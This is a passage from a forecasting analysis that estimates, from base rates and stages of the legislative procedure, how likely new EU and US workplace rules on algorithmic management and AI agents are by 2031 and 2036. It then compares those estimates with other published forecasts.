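The American hazard table is a poor guide to the EU. It would give a new EU law the same 3 percent chance in five years as an act of Congress, although since 1995 the EU has passed four laws on automated decisions that reach workers: the 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR, the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive.

Another of Sevilla and Erdil's corrections applies when these four laws are the reference class. The observation period starts in 1995 because the first law dates from that year, so that law provides no information about the rate and is not counted. The other three laws in 31 years imply a 36 percent chance of another within five years and 57 percent within ten. Counting the AI Act and the Platform Work Directive separately may overstate the rate, because both date from 2024 and came out of the same political moment.

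Adoption is only the middle of the process, however. The Platform Work Directive took five years from proposal to national deadline. If the Commission publishes its Quality Jobs Act on December 15, 2026, as it now plans, the same pace gives these dates:

| Stage | Platform Work Directive | Same pace from December 15, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commission proposal | December 2021 | December 2026 |
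| Adoption | October 2024 | October 2029 |
| National deadline | December 2, 2026 | December 2031 |
| Laws in force in 14 countries | not yet | after 2031 |

So even with a smooth passage, the deadline would fall only weeks before the first closing date. The day before the platform deadline, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. About half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation, and France was still drafting. For fourteen countries to have national laws by the end of 2031, the process would have to be much faster than last time, and the chance of that is about 2 percent.

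The 2036 date leaves room for delay. To reach it, the EU would probably have to adopt a directive by the end of 2033, and the base rate for another EU law within seven years is 46 percent. Estimating each stage of the procedure gives a similar figure. If the chance is 90 percent that the Commission proposes binding rules on algorithmic management for ordinary employees, 60 percent that Parliament and the member states then adopt them by 2033, and 85 percent that 14 countries have put them into effect three years later, the combined chance is 46 percent. These estimates are judgements, and the middle one is the least certain because the proposal is already late, unions want it rewritten, and the governments that must approve it have been slow to apply the last directive. A forecast of about 45 percent is reasonable.

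Procedure is a better guide than history to the near date, because a directive has to pass through stages that take a known minimum of time. Congress has no such timetable and can leave a bill untouched for decades or pass one within two months of a subway crash.

### A rule that names AI agents

No class fits AI agents well, because employers have used them for less than three years. They have accumulated 2.8 technology-years since Klarna's announcement in February 2024. With no events, the formula gives a 64 percent chance of a rule by the end of 2031 and 78 percent by the end of 2036. These figures would not change if a state agency had already adopted a regulation without much publicity, because the formula gives the same answer for zero events as for one.

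Those figures are almost certainly too high. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does badly when the observation period is short and there is reason to expect a long wait. The blog post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* says that Laplace's rule typically overestimates the chance of something unprecedented, and recommends starting from similar cases instead. The closest cases here are the state limits on older technologies.

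| Reference class | Rules | Technology-years | By 2031 | By 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI agents alone | 0 | 2.8 | 64% | 78% |
| State limits on four technologies adopted since 1970 | 4 | 68 | 25% | 42% |
| State limits on all six | 6 | 188 | 15% | 27% |

In the 2015 test, the lags for older technologies predicted slower state action on AI than actually occurred, so the true figure is probably above those in the bottom two rows. Illinois regulated AI hiring tools about four years after employers began buying them, and the same lag for agents would bring regulation in 2028. Legislators also already know the term, since California's SB 1159 refers to "autonomous agents", though not in employment law.

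However, legislators rarely need to name agents, and California's AB 1609 works without naming them. Drafters who want a law to last will tend to avoid a term that may sound dated in five years. The estimate therefore falls between the classes, at 45 percent by the end of 2031 and 65 percent by the end of 2036. It covers only whether a law will name agents, since existing law already binds employers that use them.

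### Other people's forecasts

Most published forecasts on AI law concern AI in general, and few cover employers. The closest to the question about Congress is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, a forecast of whether Congress would pass a law substantively regulating AI before January 1, 2026. The law had to name AI and create binding requirements. Executive orders, research funding and general privacy laws did not count. The crowd's final forecast was a 1 percent chance, and no such law passed.

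The hazard table gives a 0.7 percent chance of a federal limit on an older technology in any one year, close to RAND's 1 percent. The match is partly a coincidence. RAND's question covered every kind of AI law, which should raise the probability, but the 1 percent is the last forecast before the question closed, when Congress had almost no time left to pass one.

The forecast was much higher for a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, which asks whether the United States will introduce at least one new AI safety requirement for private companies during 2026. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which follows Metaculus's terms, put the chance at 26 percent in a copy from the spring. The main difference from RAND's question is that an executive order counts, and a president can sign one in a day. The September 2026 accord with AI companies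 was voluntary, so it does not seem to qualify.

The annual State of AI report predicted that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. State of AI's *Federal vs State AI Regulation* explains that the December 2025 order instead told the Attorney General to challenge state laws in court. The prediction was right about the subject and the president's intention but wrong about the legal instrument. Forecasts about workplace AI can fail in the same way, for instance by predicting a ban on automated dismissal when the eventual rule requires a disclosure form instead.
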